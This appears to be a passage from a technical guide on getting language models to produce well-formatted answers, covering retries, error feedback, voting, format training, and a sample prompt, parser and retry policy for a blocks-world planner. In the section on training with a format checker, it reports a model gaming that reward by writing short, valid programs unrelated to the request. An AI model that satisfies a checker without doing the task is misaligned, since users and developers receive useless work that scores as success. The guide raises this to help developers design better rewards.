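
The benefit shrinks quickly if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The next table varies the chance that the retry fails too.

| Chance that the retry also fails | Failures per call | 50 calls without a failure | 200 calls without a failure |
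|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 77.8% | 36.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 60.5% | 13.4% |

The last row shows what to expect from a deterministic model. At temperature 0, only small numerical differences between runs can change the reply, so the same prompt usually produces the same code fence again.

Retrying at a slightly higher temperature may not help. Suppose the model gives a code fence a probability of 0.9 and an opening brace 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio becomes 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Even at a temperature of 1, about nine in ten retries would start with a fence.

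Long replies vary more than bare answers, probably because they contain far more places where two tokens are almost equally likely. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 Tower of Hanoi moves at a temperature of 0.1, and it never got the same move wrong both times.

Some services don't let developers change the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave this setting out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. Changing the prompt is a more reliable way to get a different reply, and the most useful addition is the error.

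### Asking again with the specific error

*ReFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two older models. A program checked each reply and reported any format errors to the model, which then revised its answer. One task was to divide subtitles into lines of at most 42 characters, and another was to translate text using prescribed terms. The content scores measure how closely the answers matched the reference answers.

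| Model and task | Correct format, before → after | Content score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, subtitles | 45.8% → 62.5% | 40.6 → 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5, translation | 56.0% → 73.1% | 30.9 → 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, subtitles | 21.6% → 21.8% | 47.3 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, translation | 52.3% → 61.8% | 32.2 → 17.7 |

GPT-3.5 fixed many of its format errors without losing content. Llama 3 made almost no progress on subtitles, and its translations became much worse as their format improved. A program that asks a model to fix a plan's format should therefore compare the new plan with the old one, because the actions shouldn't change if only the format was wrong.

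Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, had a language model improve a repair prompt. They used simulated robots controlled by a model that they didn't train further. In each round, an optimiser read records of the robot's attempts and edited the prompts and code around the model. They kept an edit only if the robot completed more tasks with it.

The original repair prompt said the output didn't match the schema and asked for the smallest possible repair. For a navigation task, the optimiser added a list of seven common errors. The first two columns of the table summarise that list, and the last covers whether ordinary code could make the repair instead.

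| Error | Repair requested | Could code do it? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON in a Markdown code block | Remove the code block | Yes |
| Conversational text around the JSON | Return only the object | Yes, if there is only one object |
| No `executable_plan` field | Add the field, as a list | No |
| Invalid action number | Use a number from the available set | No |
| Too many actions | Stay within the maximum | Only by cutting the plan short |
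| Plan entry that isn't an object | Use an object with an action number and name | Sometimes |
| Plan entry without an action number | Add the number | Yes, if the action's name is valid |

The seven-item list is a useful record of what goes wrong, but asking a model to remove a code fence wastes a call. None of the items concerns preconditions, so a repaired plan may still be impossible to execute. The prompt also requires a non-empty plan, which gives the model no way to report that it found none.

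Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the repair prompt separately. With all the changes together, the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks outside the optimiser's set rose from 66.0% to 75.3% in navigation and from 26.4% to 39.4% in handling objects. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever version did best on those same tasks.

Repetition also persisted in the study. Some of the changes included an instruction not to copy a plan that had already failed, but the share of new object-handling plans identical to the previous one fell only from about 21% to 18%.

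### Is a malformed reply a sign of bad reasoning?

Meyerson and colleagues treat a malformed reply as a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. They discard the reply and query the model again instead of repairing it, and they do the same with any reply that reaches 750 tokens.

They also take a vote on every move. The program keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. If each reply is right with probability `p`, only one wrong answer is competing and the replies are independent, then a required lead of `k` votes gives:

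```
chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With `p` at 0.999, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, while a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The system made no errors in the actual run.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the greatest danger is a move that the model gets wrong repeatedly. To see whether discarding malformed replies helped, Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves. They found many more with a parser that repaired common format errors, and fewer with one that rejected malformed replies.

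The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, however, because the stricter parser also checked that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once, and a position with a missing disk is wrong whatever its layout. The authors report that preliminary experiments linked bad formatting to confusion, but give no figures for them.

The evidence about length is clearer. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. In one example, the model made an early mistake that left it unable to make sense of the rules, and it kept contradicting itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit in use for that part of the run. The faulty reasoning therefore caused the format error, an answer that broke off in the middle of a list.

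Nearly all the answers that GPT-4o put inside code fences in the maths test were right. Even the stricter Hanoi parser ignored fences and explanations, because it searched the whole reply for the two marked answers. So it makes sense to tolerate the text that models habitually wrap around an answer, but to be suspicious of a damaged answer or an unusually long reply.

A well-formatted answer can still come from unsound reasoning. One Hanoi move took 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly proposed putting disk 13 on top of disk 2. Both wrong replies in the published examples had the right format and included every disk. A validator would have rejected the move immediately.

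### Training the model to follow a format

Developers who can train a model have two main options. One is supervised training, in which they collect prompts with ideal replies and train the model to make the tokens in those replies more probable. If the ideal reply is `6` followed by the end marker, the model learns to write the number and then stop.

Reinforcement learning with a format checker doesn't need ideal replies. In the method that Yao, Huang and colleagues tested, the model answers a question, and a program gives the reply +1 if the format is right and −1 if it isn't. Training then makes well-formed replies more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits other changes:

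```
reward = format score − penalty for moving away from the original model
```

They trained Llama 3 8B in both ways and tested it on subtitles it hadn't seen during training.

| Training | Correct format | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 47.3 |
| Supervised examples | 38.2% | 63.6 |
| Format checker | 99.8% | 40.9 |
| Supervised examples, then format checker | 75.5% | 61.6 |

The model learned from the examples where to divide the text, but they did little to help it meet the line limit. The checker almost eliminated format errors but lowered the content score by more than 6 points. Using both gave most of the benefit of each.

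The improvement hardly carried over to other formats. In a separate experiment, training on the subtitle format alone raised compliance with that format from 21.6% to 95.0%, but changed compliance on each of three other tasks by less than 3 percentage points. Training on the translation rules left subtitle compliance at 21.6%. A developer who wants JSON plans would therefore do better to train on JSON plans than to rely on a model trained on other formats.

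A format checker can also reward useless answers. Another task was to write laboratory procedures in a special programming language, and training on it raised the share of programs that compiled from 13.3% to 52.6%. But in the example that Yao, Huang and colleagues examined, the model wrote a short, valid program unrelated to the request.

The same could happen with plans. A checker that accepts any JSON list of known actions would give full marks to `{"plan": ["pick-up B", "put-down B"]}` on every problem, even though this plan can run only when B starts clear on the table and leaves the blocks where they were. Using a validator for the reward avoids this, because the plan must also reach the goal. Training can reinforce successful plans only once the model produces some, so supervised examples are a sensible first step.

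These results come from a model released in 2024. Most current models already return a bare number when told to, as GitKraken's test showed, so training is mainly worth considering for small models or unusual formats.

### A prompt, a parser and a retry rule

A prompt for the three-block problem could combine these methods as follows. It uses the status values from the earlier plan schema but replaces the `reason` field with the model's working.

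```
[The blocks, the four actions, the starting state and the goal]

Find a shortest plan. Each pick-up, put-down, stack or unstack
counts as one action. You can work through the problem first.

A program will read your answer. End your reply with one line
in one of these forms, replacing the sample actions with yours:

ANSWER: {"status": "solved", "plan": ["pick-up X", "stack X Y"]}
ANSWER: {"status": "unsolvable", "plan": []}
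ANSWER: {"status": "not_determined", "plan": []}

Use "unsolvable" if no plan can reach the goal. Use
"not_determined" if the description leaves out a fact you need.
```

The sample actions use X and Y, which are not block names in the problem, so that the parser will detect when the model copies the sample.

This Python parser accepts explanations, code fences and bold text around the answer, but doesn't repair the answer:

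```python
import json

BLOCKS = "ABC"
ACTIONS = [f"{v} {x}" for v in ("pick-up", "put-down") for x in BLOCKS]
ACTIONS += [f"{v} {x} {y}" for v in ("stack", "unstack")
            for x in BLOCKS for y in BLOCKS if x != y]
STATUSES = ["solved", "unsolvable", "not_determined"]

def read_reply(text):
    lines = [line.strip(" *`") for line in text.splitlines()]
    found = [line[7:].strip(" *`") for line in lines
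             if line.startswith("ANSWER:")]
    if len(found) != 1:
        raise ValueError(f"expected one ANSWER line, found {len(found)}")
    data = json.loads(found[0])
    if not isinstance(data, dict) or set(data) != {"status", "plan"}:
        raise ValueError("the only fields must be status and plan")
    status, plan = data["status"], data["plan"]
    if status not in STATUSES or not isinstance(plan, list):
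        raise ValueError("unknown status, or plan is not a list")
    unknown = [a for a in plan if a not in ACTIONS]
    if unknown:
        raise ValueError(f"these actions do not exist: {unknown}")
    if (status == "solved") != (len(plan) > 0):
        raise ValueError("include actions only if the status is solved")
    return status, plan
```

If the parser accepts a plan, a validator executes it. A planner can then confirm that six actions is the shortest possible length. The program saves every reply and makes at most two retries, according to these rules:

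| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The reply reached the token limit | Ask again with a higher limit |
| No `ANSWER` line | Ask again, and mention that `not_determined` is an acceptable answer |
| Any other parser error | Send back the reply and the error, and ask the model to correct the answer line |
| The validator rejects the plan | Send back the failed step and the reason, and record a planning error |
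| `unsolvable` | Check with a planner |
| `not_determined` | Find the missing fact, or send the problem to a person |
| Still no valid plan after two retries | Report a failure, and don't insert a default plan |

For example, if the model returns the earlier four-action plan that starts with `pick-up B` and fails at the third action, the program sends this message along with the original problem and the model's reply:

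```
Action 3, pick-up A, is not possible because C is on top of A.
Write a new plan from the original starting state. End with one
ANSWER line in the same form as before.
```
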